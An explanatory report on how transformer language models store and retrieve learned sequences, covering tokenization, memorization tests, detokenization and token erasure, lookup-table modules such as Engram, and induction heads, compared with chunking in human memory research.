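# How transformer language models store and retrieve learned sequences

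## What a stored sequence is, and which parts of a transformer can hold one

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The design dates from 2017, and most of today's large language models, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are versions of it. These models can continue texts from their training data. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) mentions commercial models that reproduce much of the first Harry Potter book word for word when given the opening of its first chapter. Transformers can also copy a list of nonsense that a user has just typed, and treat the fragments of a rare word as one word. The output alone does not show whether anything inside the model corresponds to a stored sequence, held as one item in the way people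 seem to hold a proverb or a familiar phone number.

### Tokens, one at a time

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, put the average at three to four characters of English. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text before the model receives it. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words are usually split into several. The running example here, from Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, is "waxwing", the name of a bird, which becomes w|ax|wing.

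The second cut in "waxwing" happens to fall between the word's two parts, "wax" and "wing", but the first splits "wax". Such mismatches are typical of byte-pair encoding. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2026) stresses that it is a compression algorithm, so its boundaries follow the frequencies of a corpus and not the structure of the language. GPT-2's tokenizer, for instance, divides "don't" into "don" and "'t", whereas a standard linguistic convention divides it into "do" and "n't".

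The model's probability for a longer text is a product of next-token probabilities. After some context c,

P(w, ax, wing | c) = P(w | c) × P(ax | c, w) × P(wing | c, w, ax).

Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write text, a program runs the model, picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

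A transformer can recite a passage without storing it in one piece. At each step, it only has to favour the right next token given the text so far, including the tokens it has just produced. A model could produce the same line of verse from a single stored record or from a long series of separate tendencies, each taking effect once the previous one has produced its token.

### What happens inside

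Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Each layer adds to the vector twice, first from its attention heads and then from its feed-forward part (often called the MLP).

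An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. At the position of "wing", for example, the head computes a query vector from the hidden state there. It also computes a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at each position up to and including "wing". Each position's score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. If "ax" gets 0.7, "w" 0.2 and "wing" itself 0.1, the result is 0.7 v(ax) + 0.2 v(w) + 0.1 v(wing). The head multiplies this result by a final matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at "wing".

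Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. In "waxwing", the position of "w" receives nothing from the "ax" and "wing" that follow, so the last token is the first position where information about the whole word can be available. Earlier studies that Feucht and colleagues cite found information about whole names gathered at the last token.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It consists of many neurons, and each neuron u has an input vector k(u) and an output vector v(u). For a hidden state x the layer adds

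g(x·k(1)) v(1) + g(x·k(2)) v(2) + …

where g is a simple nonlinear function. A neuron's input vector thus acts as a pattern detector, and its output vector is what the layer adds when the pattern is present, which is why many researchers compare the layer to a key-value memory. It can respond to "wing preceded by w and ax" only if attention has already brought the news of "w" and "ax" to that position.

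After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because each head and each feed-forward layer adds its output to the hidden state, an analyst can work out how much each one directly raised or lowered the score of "wing".

### In the weights or in the prompt

A transformer can hold a sequence in its weights or in its prompt. The weights are the matrices that compute queries, keys, values and neuron responses. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The prompt is the text the model is currently processing, and the hidden states computed from it exist only for that run.

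A model can output a sequence verbatim because its weights store it or because the prompt contains it, and researchers have sometimes confused the two. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the difference. Told to "repeat after me", ChatGPT reproduced a line from *Star Trek* that was probably in its training data, and it reproduced newly written prose just as exactly. In a larger test with 3,000 passages of each kind, the open model OLMo 2 32B repeated training and non-training text at equal rates, because it was copying from the prompt.

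A prompt can also carry a sequence less visibly. One published procedure uses optimization to find a short prompt, often gibberish, that makes a model output a target sentence. Under this procedure, the sentence counts as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues reproduced the procedure's success on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, using Llama 2 13B. They then had the same success with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after that model's training ended.

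The cleanest example of storage in the weights is artificial. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each. Random bits have no grammar or meaning from which to guess the next one, so a model that predicts them well must have stored them in its weights. (The threshold was 90% of next bits correct, with the true preceding bits supplied each time, which is much easier than reciting a string unaided.) In models with one attention layer and one feed-forward block, they also tested which part stored the strings. Halfway through training they switched to a new set of strings, and the model forgot the old ones. When they combined the feed-forward weights from before the switch with the new attention weights, the hybrid again predicted the old strings better than chance. So the feed-forward weights held at least some of what the model knew about particular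 strings, while attention supplied the cue. This is a toy setting, and a full-sized language model may not divide the work so neatly.

Recall from the weights also starts from a prompt, but that prompt contains only a cue for the continuation. When a model copies from its context, the prompt contains the continuation itself.

### Calling a passage memorized

The standard behavioural test is k-extractability. A training sequence is k-extractable if the model, given its first k tokens, reproduces the next k exactly under greedy decoding. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses k = 32. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) instead requires the model to reproduce the whole rest of the passage.

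The test is strict enough that a single token can make a passage fail. Suppose that at the twentieth token the true continuation has probability 0.47 and a rival has 0.51. Greedy decoding takes the rival and the passage fails, although sampling from the probabilities might produce it almost half the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that choosing the most probable token at each step can still produce a text that is fairly improbable overall. A looser criterion, (n, p)-discoverable extraction, counts a passage if the probability of producing it at least once in n sampled attempts is p or higher. A passage with a 1% chance per attempt passes at p = 0.95 with about 300 attempts.

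It also counts too much as memorized, because some text is easy to guess. Prashanth and colleagues give the example of code that counts upward, "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3", which a model can continue perfectly without having seen that stretch. They call this reconstruction. Short passages can also be guessed. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of ten-token continuations from Wikipedia text in its training data and about 1.8% of comparable ones from articles written later, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was due to predictable text.

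To address this, they compare each candidate with matched text that the model cannot have seen, and claim memorization only when the candidate's probability is higher than that baseline allows. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token continuations from books, the threshold was as low as 10⁻²⁷ in one case. That is an average probability of about 0.29 per token, which is far too high for unfamiliar prose. A model can therefore memorize text from a book and still never output it.

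All of these tests concern behaviour. A single record and a chain of small tendencies would both pass.

### Looking beneath the output

To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine or alter hidden states. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from hidden states, for instance whether a given "wing" ends "waxwing" or "lapwing". High accuracy shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it, and a flexible enough probe may learn the task by itself. The logit lens takes a hidden state from a middle layer and converts it into a token prediction as if it came from the last layer, though in some models these predictions make little sense. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single directions will correspond to things a person can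 name. The reconstruction is imperfect, and Ferrando and colleagues report evidence that its errors shift the model's predictions much more than random noise does.

Ablation removes a component, or replaces its output with an average, to see what depends on it. Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with their mean over 1,024 random documents. Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see what it causes. In the same study, one run had "waxwing" in its earlier text and the other had random tokens there. They copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. Both methods give causal evidence, which probes cannot, but they can also mislead. Removing a component by setting its output to zero can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, and other components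 sometimes compensate for the missing one, which makes an important component look unnecessary.

### The chunk in memory research

Psychologists have a word for a sequence stored and recalled as one item: a chunk. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, argued that immediate memory is severely limited and that people stretch the limit by recoding what they take in. The letters AWOLNASAMIA are a burden until one sees AWOL, NASA and MIA, an example from Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*

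The best-known evidence comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) had three players, from novice to master, copy positions in plain view and rebuild others after seeing them for five seconds. Successive glances in the first task and long pauses in the second marked the boundaries between groups of pieces, or chunks. Masters recall real game positions far better than novices but do about as badly on random ones, so their advantage is larger familiar chunks, not greater memory capacity. *Expert Chess Memory* later retested the method and found that the two-second pause still marked chunk boundaries, although the masters' chunks were substantially larger than in 1973.

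In *What's in a Name?*, Gobet, Lloyd-Kelly and Lane (2016) complain that "chunk" has come to mean different things in different theories, such as a piece of factual knowledge in one model of the mind and a condition–action rule in another. They also distinguish deliberate chunking, as in a mnemonic, from automatic chunking, which builds up unnoticed with experience. Automatic chunking is the closer parallel to what happens in a network trained on text. Four properties of chunks recur in this literature, and each suggests something to look for in a language model.

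1. One internal code for the whole. In automatic chunking as Gobet and colleagues describe it, short-term memory holds a pointer to the chunk in long-term memory instead of all its elements. For waxwing, that would be a hidden state that stands for the bird and not just for the letters "wing".
2. Recall of the whole from a cue. *Chunking of Control* describes how calling up a sequential chunk brings back both its parts and their order. Extractability is the nearest test for a model, and a weak one, since a chain passes it too.
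3. Strong links inside, weak links across the boundary. This is the definition that Gobet and co-workers gave in 2001. A transformer offers no pauses to time, because every token takes the same number of layers, so a boundary would have to show up in the probabilities, or in how far the damage spreads when someone deletes a part.
4. Reuse inside larger sequences. Singaravadivelan and Langley (2026), in *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks*, build chunks out of simpler elements or lower-level chunks, and the same chunk can serve in many larger ones.

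This report combines the four properties as a standard for judging language models, though none of these authors proposes them together as a definition. A stored sequence might well meet some of the properties and fail others.

Tokenizers make this definition harder to apply. A word frequent enough to be one token has a single code from the start, its input vector, which recurs in every sentence that contains the word. That code meets the first and last properties before the network does any computation, only because the word's letters often occurred together in the tokenizer's training corpus. Better evidence has to come from words like "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into pieces that only the network can combine.

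## How tokens are joined into larger units

The word "waxwing" enters the network as three separate vectors, for the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and only the last is related to birds. A model that can answer a question about waxwings must have combined these vectors somewhere in its layers. Researchers call this detokenization and usually describe it in two steps. In the first few layers, attention heads at the position of "wing" bring in information from "w" and "ax". Feed-forward layers then respond to the combination and add a vector for the whole word to the residual stream at "wing". That position then represents the bird, and later layers can use it much as they would a single-token word.

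### Attention gathers the pieces

Part of the first step can be read off the weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the first attention layer of the small version of GPT-2 without running the model on any text. The input to that layer is simple enough to allow this. At each position it is the token's vector plus a vector for the position, divided by a normalizing factor σ. Multiplying out the product of query and key splits each attention score into six terms, one of which depends on the two tokens and, apart from the scaling, on nothing else. For the pair "ax" and "wing" it is

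e(wing) · W · e(ax) / (σ(wing) σ(ax))

where e(wing) and e(ax) are the input vectors of the two tokens and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If this term is large, the head at "wing" favours "ax" wherever "ax" stands in the text.

The term lets an analyst rank all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as partners for a given token. For "iens", head 7 ranked "sap" and "Al" highest, which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "Jackson", it ranked Peter, Jesse and Michael highly. The team then compared each head's rankings with how often pairs of tokens occur side by side in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88. Head 1, which mostly gives high scores to a second copy of the same token, scored 0.40. Two of the other terms depend on position, and together they raise the scores of nearby tokens. Head 7 therefore attends to nearby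 tokens that often go with the current one, whether the two are fragments of a word or a first name and a surname.

This covers only the first layer, and only pairs of tokens. Kamoda and co-workers also point out that the mechanism is unnecessary for words that are already one token, and that they have not found what switches it off for those words. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, provide evidence that it is switched off. They ran 5,571 two-token words through Llama 2 7B and measured how strongly the second token attended to the first. Attention was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. Compared with the two-token words, single-token words attended to the preceding token much less in those first layers and more in later ones.

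### Feed-forward layers supply the word

A word like "waxwing" has no input vector of its own to compare with a hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues therefore began with single-token words, such as "cats", and fed them to the model in pieces, as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked which vector in the model's input vocabulary was closest to the hidden state at the last piece (a variant of the logit lens). By layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the closest vector was the one for the original word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words were matched correctly in at least one layer. Misspelled words, which the tokenizer also splits, were matched to the correct word about 40% of the time at best.

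The same comparison works on the output of a single feed-forward layer. In the misspelling experiment, some feed-forward layer produced a vector matching the intended word in 70% of cases, usually a few layers before the whole hidden state came to resemble it. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", the team then deleted only the feed-forward outputs that pointed to the full word, about 5% of the layers. The share of words that could be read from the last piece dropped from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen outputs changed little.

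Some drop was inevitable because the team chose what to delete using the same measure they used to score the result. A second test avoids this problem. The team split country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. The model was right 88% of the time, compared with 95% when the names were intact. Random deletions lowered accuracy to 74%, and deleting the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore relied on the matching outputs to identify the country.

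Kaplan and co-workers conclude that the feed-forward layers hold an "inner lexicon", a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They call it soft because a word's representation may combine several stored vectors and the model may retrieve the word in more than one layer. This fits the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories, and it means that a word's entry probably has no single location in the weights. The deletion experiments all used words for which the model already had an input vector, so they apply to "waxwing" only by analogy.

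### One vector for the whole word

For words that the tokenizer normally splits into several tokens, the team took the hidden state at the last token and inserted it as an input vector into a new prompt, which instructed the same model to repeat a word twice. For "waxwing", the model receives one vector, taken from the position of "wing", and has to produce "w", "ax" and "wing". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B reproduced the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never been given such vectors as input during training. Most of the words that the team could decode became decodable after three to five layers, and a few took as many as fifteen.

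For 22.6% of the words, the model could not write the word from any layer's vector. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the inner lexicon. But the method could also be at fault, since the model has to recognise an unfamiliar kind of input and then spell the word correctly. The figure is better taken as an upper limit on the share of words without their own code, at least for this model and this sample of text.

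Another experiment tested whether the hidden state at a word's last token reflects the complete word or just a familiar run of letters. The team made 10,000 nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, keeping each token in a position where it normally occurs. A classifier that assigned each hidden state to the group of its nearest neighbours could not distinguish words from nonwords in the first layers, but it was right 89% of the time at layer 13. Using the state at the second-to-last token instead, it was right only 61% of the time, even though the tokens up to that point also belong together in real words.

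However, a model may recognize a multi-token name before reaching its last token. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, note that a model that has read "The", "E" and "iff" may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower. But "Space" could begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station", so the model needs more tokens to identify the name.

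The strongest evidence that these vectors work as words comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who used them to add new entries to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B. They mapped the hidden state of each multi-token word back to the space of input and output vectors, adjusted the mapping briefly on 20 million tokens, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, the model with the new entries predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. Accuracy was 47.3% when each new entry was instead the average of the vectors of the word's pieces. In Arabic, where the tokenizer splits words into more pieces, the averages lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 21.1%, while the entries made from hidden states kept it at 53.2%. The new entries reduced the number of tokens the model had to read by 10.5% to 14.5%, depending on the data.

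A vector taken from one sentence thus worked as the same word in other sentences. This is good evidence for the first property of a chunk, a single internal code, and for the fourth, reuse inside larger sequences. The new vectors needed some training before the model could use them this well.

### Token erasure

If the hidden state at the last position comes to represent the whole word, it may no longer need to represent the separate tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and co-workers tested this with linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe used the hidden state at one position to predict the current token, the next token, or one of the three previous tokens. The team trained a separate set of probes for each layer on 428,000 tokens of varied text.

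After several layers, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens at most positions, but not at the last token of a name. In "Star Wars", for example, their accuracy for both "Star" and "Wars" fell rapidly at the position of "Wars", with no comparable drop at "Star". The test used 5,063 prompts about people, places and works for which Llama 2 gave the right answer. The same drop appeared at the ends of ordinary multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles, about 80,000 cases. The team calls this drop erasure and regards it as a trace of a process that turns groups of tokens into words.

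They then used the footprint to find the units. Their erasure score is high for a stretch of text if the probes lose the tokens inside it, and low if they also lose tokens that lie before it. Let d(x, y) be the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probe at token x gives to token y. For "waxwing" in "saw a waxwing", the score is

[ d(wing, wing) + d(wing, ax) + d(wing, w) + d(ax, w) − d(w, a) − d(w, saw) − d(ax, a) ] / 7

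The first term raises the score if the last token is no longer readable at its own position. The next three add to the score when tokens within the word become unreadable, and the last three subtract from it when tokens before the word do. Dividing by the number of terms makes scores comparable across sequences of different lengths. The fragment "ax|wing" scores lower if "w" becomes unreadable at "wing", because "w" lies outside the fragment. A whole word should therefore score higher than its parts.

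This is close to the third property of a chunk, strong links inside and weak links across the boundary. To divide a document, the procedure scores every possible stretch, keeps the highest, and then keeps adding the next highest that does not overlap those already kept. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring stretches were "dramatic" (0.582) and "twists" (0.555), followed by "low bass" and "flat ninths,". Leftovers such as ", and fast whole" (0.016) scored lowest.

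Averaged over 500 Wikipedia articles, the method gave a vocabulary of about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but the method missed most of the multi-token words and names in the articles. Llama 3's tokenizer has four times as many tokens, so it splits fewer words. For that model, the method gave about 900 sequences, and only 5% were multi-token words or names. The others included longer phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", and pieces of code. On a more mixed body of text, high-scoring sequences for Llama 2 included "storm", "excursion" and a line of 72 equals signs.

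The main difficulty is that nobody has a list of the units a model uses, so a strange entry may be a real unit that no linguist would recognise or a mistake of the method. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they tested only names the model knew and only Llama models. The low recall also makes it hard to use the score to test a particular word. For example, "silences" scored 0.203, though it is surely as much a word as "twists".

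### Whether the tokens are gone

The probes show only that a linear classifier trained on general text can no longer recover the information from the hidden state. The information may still be there, although the term "erased" suggests that it is gone.

The repetition experiment of Kaplan and colleagues used one of the same models and worked best from layers 5 to 7, which fall within the range over which the erasure score measures its drop. If the position of "wing" had lost every trace of "w" and "ax", the model could not have written all three tokens from that one vector. It wrote all of a word's tokens in 64% of cases. The two studies used different samples of words, so they do not prove that the model repeated the same words whose tokens the probes could no longer detect. But erasure is so consistent that it must have affected many of the words in the repetition test.

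A probe for earlier tokens could fail at the ends of words for two reasons. The state may still contain each token, but in a different form from the one the probe learned. A probe trained mostly on ordinary positions learns how the model represents "the previous token was ax" at those positions, and it will fail at the ends of words if the model represents it differently there. Alternatively, the state may identify only the word, with the model recovering its tokens afterwards from its weights. The model must be able to do this anyway, since it writes "waxwing" one token at a time. Training a probe only on the last tokens of words would help distinguish these explanations, because success on words absent from its training set would show that the state still contains the individual tokens.

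The second possibility is more like a chunk in human memory. Someone who remembers NASA as one item can produce the four letters on demand without keeping them in mind. In either case, the model has recoded the tokens, so "erased" is too strong a word.

### Phrases that end in "up"

A model has to join the pieces of a split word because they mean little separately. But the parts of a phrase such as "pick up" are themselves words, and a reader can often work out the meaning of a verb with "up" from its parts. Linguists have long argued over whether people still store common phrases whole. One finding in favour is that listeners asked to press a button when they hear "up" react more slowly if it comes in a very frequent phrase, which suggests the word is harder to pick out there.

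Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in language models. They trained a classifier on hidden states to distinguish the preposition "up" from other words, then applied it to "up" after a verb. If the model treats a frequent phrase as one unit, "up" should look less like the ordinary preposition there. They tested OLMo-3 7B on 4,081 different phrases and three small models on 1,039. The small models were trained on 150 million tokens, less than half the number of words that a college-aged person has heard or read. They separated each phrase's frequency from its predictability, which is how likely "up" is to follow the verb. For example, a phrase with a rare verb that nearly always takes "up" is predictable but infrequent.

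Phrases that were more frequent or more predictable got lower classifier scores in all four models. In OLMo-3, the average score at the final layer was 8.25 log-odds. A phrase one standard deviation more frequent than average scored 1.00 lower, and a phrase one standard deviation more predictable than average scored 2.72 lower. In the small models, the same increase in frequency lowered the score by 0.42 to 0.74, and the same increase in predictability lowered it by at most 0.23.

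One objection is that "up" means something else in many common phrases, such as "give up". A second experiment also trained the classifier on words that merely contain the letters, such as "cup" and "puppy". Frequency still had an effect in every model. Predictability still had an effect in OLMo-3, but among the small models it had no effect in one, the expected effect in another and the opposite effect in the largest. In the speech recognition model Whisper, the part that writes out the text showed both effects, while the part that processes the sound showed neither clearly. These results don't fully support the abstract's claim that both factors drive storage in all models.

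The effect makes the word a less typical "up", but still easy for the classifier to identify. In OLMo-3, a phrase one standard deviation above average in both respects would score about 4.5, which corresponds to a 99% probability that the word is "up". The probe does much worse at the end of "Star Wars", although there it had to pick one token out of tens of thousands.

Houghton and colleagues argue that if the model built the phrase from its parts, "up" would have the same representation everywhere. This is too strict for a transformer, where attention changes each hidden state according to its context. The final-layer state at "up" is also used to predict the next token, and different words tend to follow "up" in "pick up" than in "up the hill". Some of the difference in representation may therefore come from prediction rather than storage. That would fit with the difference generally growing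 with depth. However, predictability already had an effect in the early layers of the larger models. The result fits a gradual scale, where phrases become more unit-like the more often they occur, better than it fits a list of stored phrases. No one has yet shown that removing a component disrupts the model's handling of "pick up" but not of "pick" and "up", as the deletion experiments did for words.

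### Giving the model a table

If early layers are used to recognise fixed combinations of tokens, a model might do better to look them up in a table. Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a module based on this idea, Engram, in January 2026. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the state at the final token decodes only to "Wales", a country in the United Kingdom. It represents a royal title by layer 4, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife by layer 5, and Diana herself at layer 6. A lookup could in principle identify her in one step.

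Engram works on suffix n-grams, which are the last two and the last three tokens at each position. At "wing" in "waxwing", these are ax|wing and w|ax|wing. The module first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%. That still leaves almost 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, far too many for a table with one row each. Engram therefore uses hashing, in which a fixed formula turns each n-gram into a row number and different n-grams sometimes get the same row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, the module uses eight formulas for each length, each with its own table, since two n-grams are unlikely to collide in all eight. It joins the retrieved rows into one vector e.

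This vector is the same in every sentence. It may be wrong for the present one, because of a collision or because the phrase has several meanings. So the hidden state h at that position, which already reflects the context, controls how much of it gets through:

gate = sigmoid( norm(h) · norm(K e) / √d )

Here K is a learned matrix, d is the number of entries in each vector, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and sigmoid maps its input to a number between 0 and 1. The module multiplies a second learned transformation of e by this gate, smooths the result slightly over neighbouring positions and adds it to the residual stream. If h and e do not match well, the gate is close to zero and the module adds little to the residual stream.

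Cheng and colleagues tested whether a model does better with some of its parameters in the table instead of in ordinary feed-forward blocks. Their baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Most of its parameters are therefore idle for any given token, as are most rows of a table. They kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and varied how they split the idle parameters between experts and table. The best split gave 20% to 25% to the table. With less, the model had to rebuild fixed patterns by computation, and with much more, it lost computation that it needed for other things. Even with about 60% in the table, it did no worse than the model without one.

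They then trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on 262 billion tokens. In one of them, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts. The model with the table did better on every benchmark reported. It scored 60.4% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, compared with 57.4% for the other model (the abstract gives the gain as 3.4 points, but the paper's results give 3.0). It also scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 2.4 points higher on the mathematics test MATH. In a task that requires finding several items in a long text, accuracy was 97.0% with the table and 84.2% without it, even when the team compared models that predicted text equally well before training on long documents.

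The memory helped more with reasoning than with facts, which is surprising at first. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the gain was just 0.2 points. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table assembles names and phrases, which frees the early layers that used to do this for other work. With the logit lens, they found that the Engram model's hidden states came close to the final prediction at an earlier layer than the baseline's did. They also compared how the two models' hidden states arrange the same set of names, taken at each name's last token, and found that layer 5 of the Engram model was most like layer 12 of the baseline. When they tried the module at each depth of a smaller model, layer 2 was the best single place for it. One round of attention was apparently enough for a useful gate, and by later layers the model had already done much of the assembling.

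The similarity between layers is indirect evidence, since two states can resemble each other without serving the same purpose. Switching off the table in the trained model is a more direct test. This cut performance on factual questions to 29–44% of its former level, while reading comprehension kept 81–93%. Together with the small gain on PopQA, this suggests that the table took over knowledge that the baseline stores in its experts and added little new knowledge. However, the test is harsh because the rest of the model never learned to work without the table.

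The gates tend to open on the last token of expressions such as "Alexander the Great", "the Milky Way" and "By the way", which is also where ordinary models represent the whole word. The team chose to show the gates that followed such patterns most clearly, and others were harder to interpret.

Like a chunk, an Engram entry has a fixed code that the model can reuse in any sentence. But the table contains a row for every sequence of two or three tokens, including pairs that straddle a word boundary, and only the gate separates units from tokens that happen to be adjacent. "Northeastern" exceeds the three-token limit because Llama 2's tokenizer splits it into four tokens, n|ort|he|astern. In an experiment with a smaller table, adding four-token sequences made the results slightly worse, probably because they took space from shorter, more frequent ones.

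### Other kinds of table

In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) set out to remove Engram's dependence on the tokenizer. Their module makes its keys from hidden states. It converts each state into a series of symbols and looks up sequences of two or three symbols. Each symbol is made of four yes-or-no values, so there are 16 possible symbols and only 4,096 possible sequences of three. Every sequence can therefore have its own row, and no collisions occur. Because the symbols come from the network rather than the text, two spellings of a name could in principle lead to the same entry.

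In models of about 2 billion parameters, the average over five benchmarks was 51.5% for a plain mixture of experts, 52.3% with Engram and 52.9% with Lngram. The best of three splits again gave about a quarter of the idle parameters to the table. Zheng and colleagues also tested the claim about depth by removing one of the 24 layers. The shortened model still averaged 52.1%, more than the full-depth baseline, although it did worse on two of the five tests. This agrees with the gain of two or three layers that they found in the middle of the network when comparing hidden states. The margins are small, and the MMLU scores, at 23% to 26%, are close to chance. With four times as much training text and a slightly different set of tests, the advantage over the baseline shrank to 0.4 points.

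A third design fills the table with vectors from another model. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) ran the million most frequent two-, three- and four-token sequences through a large trained model and stored the hidden state at each sequence's last token. A new model looked up these frozen vectors during its own training, always taking the longest match and using an ordinary Engram table when there was no match. With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, the new model averaged 53.9% over nine benchmarks, against 52.4% for Engram and 52.0% for the plain baseline. A second network with a learned adapter can thus use the information in a phrase's last-token state.

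The same study tested Engram independently of its inventors. At 2.8 billion parameters, Engram scored half a point above the baseline. At 0.92 billion, it scored 45.0%, below the baseline's 45.6%. The whole deficit came from one set of yes-or-no questions, and Engram was slightly ahead on average on the other eight tests. The large gains that DeepSeek reported have so far not appeared at these smaller scales.

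### Learned boundaries

All of these systems start from text that a tokenizer has cut up, whereas H-Net reads single bytes and learns where to cut. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A small encoder computes a hidden state for every byte, and a router compares each state with the one before it. If their similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1, falls below zero, the router starts a new chunk. The main network then processes one vector per chunk, and a decoder expands the result back into bytes. An extra term in the training objective steers the average chunk length towards a target, such as six bytes. Dang and colleagues raise this target from 5 to 6.5 bytes during training, and they report more stable training than with a fixed target. H-Net places boundaries where neighbouring states differ,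 which is close to the psychologists' definition of chunks by strong and weak links. But the designers set the target length, so the size of these chunks is weak evidence of how long a unit the model would choose without that target.

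## How a sequence in the prompt is found and continued

A transformer can also continue a sequence that was not in its training data if the sequence appeared earlier in the prompt. Suppose a text mentions a waxwing (w|ax|wing) and reaches another "w" some pages later. The model can predict "ax" by finding the earlier "w" and copying the token after it. The best understood mechanism for this consists of two attention heads in different layers. Researchers call the later one an induction head. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the discovery of this mechanism to 2021.

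### Matching and copying

The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the position just before and adds information about the token there to the residual stream. At the first "ax" it attends to "w", so the hidden state at that position reflects both "ax" and the "w" before it. Likewise, the hidden state at "wing" reflects that "ax" came before it.

The induction head computes its queries, keys and values from these richer states. Its key at the first "ax" reflects the preceding token, "w", and its query at the second "w" reflects that token itself. The key and query match, so the head attends from the second "w" to the first "ax". The value at "ax" reflects "ax" itself, and adding this value to the residual stream at the second "w" raises the score of "ax" as the next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this arrangement K-composition because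 one head's output enters another head's keys.

| Earlier position | Predecessor (in the key) | Token (in the value) | Score for the query "w" |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | whatever came before | w | 0 |
| ax | w | ax | 5 |
| wing | ax | wing | 0 |

The scores in the table are invented, but they show how sharply the head can pick out one position. If "ax" scores 5 and nine other positions score 0, softmax gives "ax" a weight of

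e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9e⁰) = 148.4 / 157.4 ≈ 0.94.

The head's output is then almost entirely the value at "ax". In a prompt of 1,000 positions, the same score would give a weight of only 0.13, because the small weights on the other 999 positions add up. To keep the weight at 0.94, the score would have to rise to about 9.7. Copying from a long prompt therefore requires a much higher score at the matching position than copying from a short one.

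Once the model has produced "ax", that becomes the current token. The key at the first "wing" matches it, and the head raises the score of "wing". The circuit copies "waxwing" as a chain of single tokens, finding its place in the prompt again at each step, and never handles the word as a whole.

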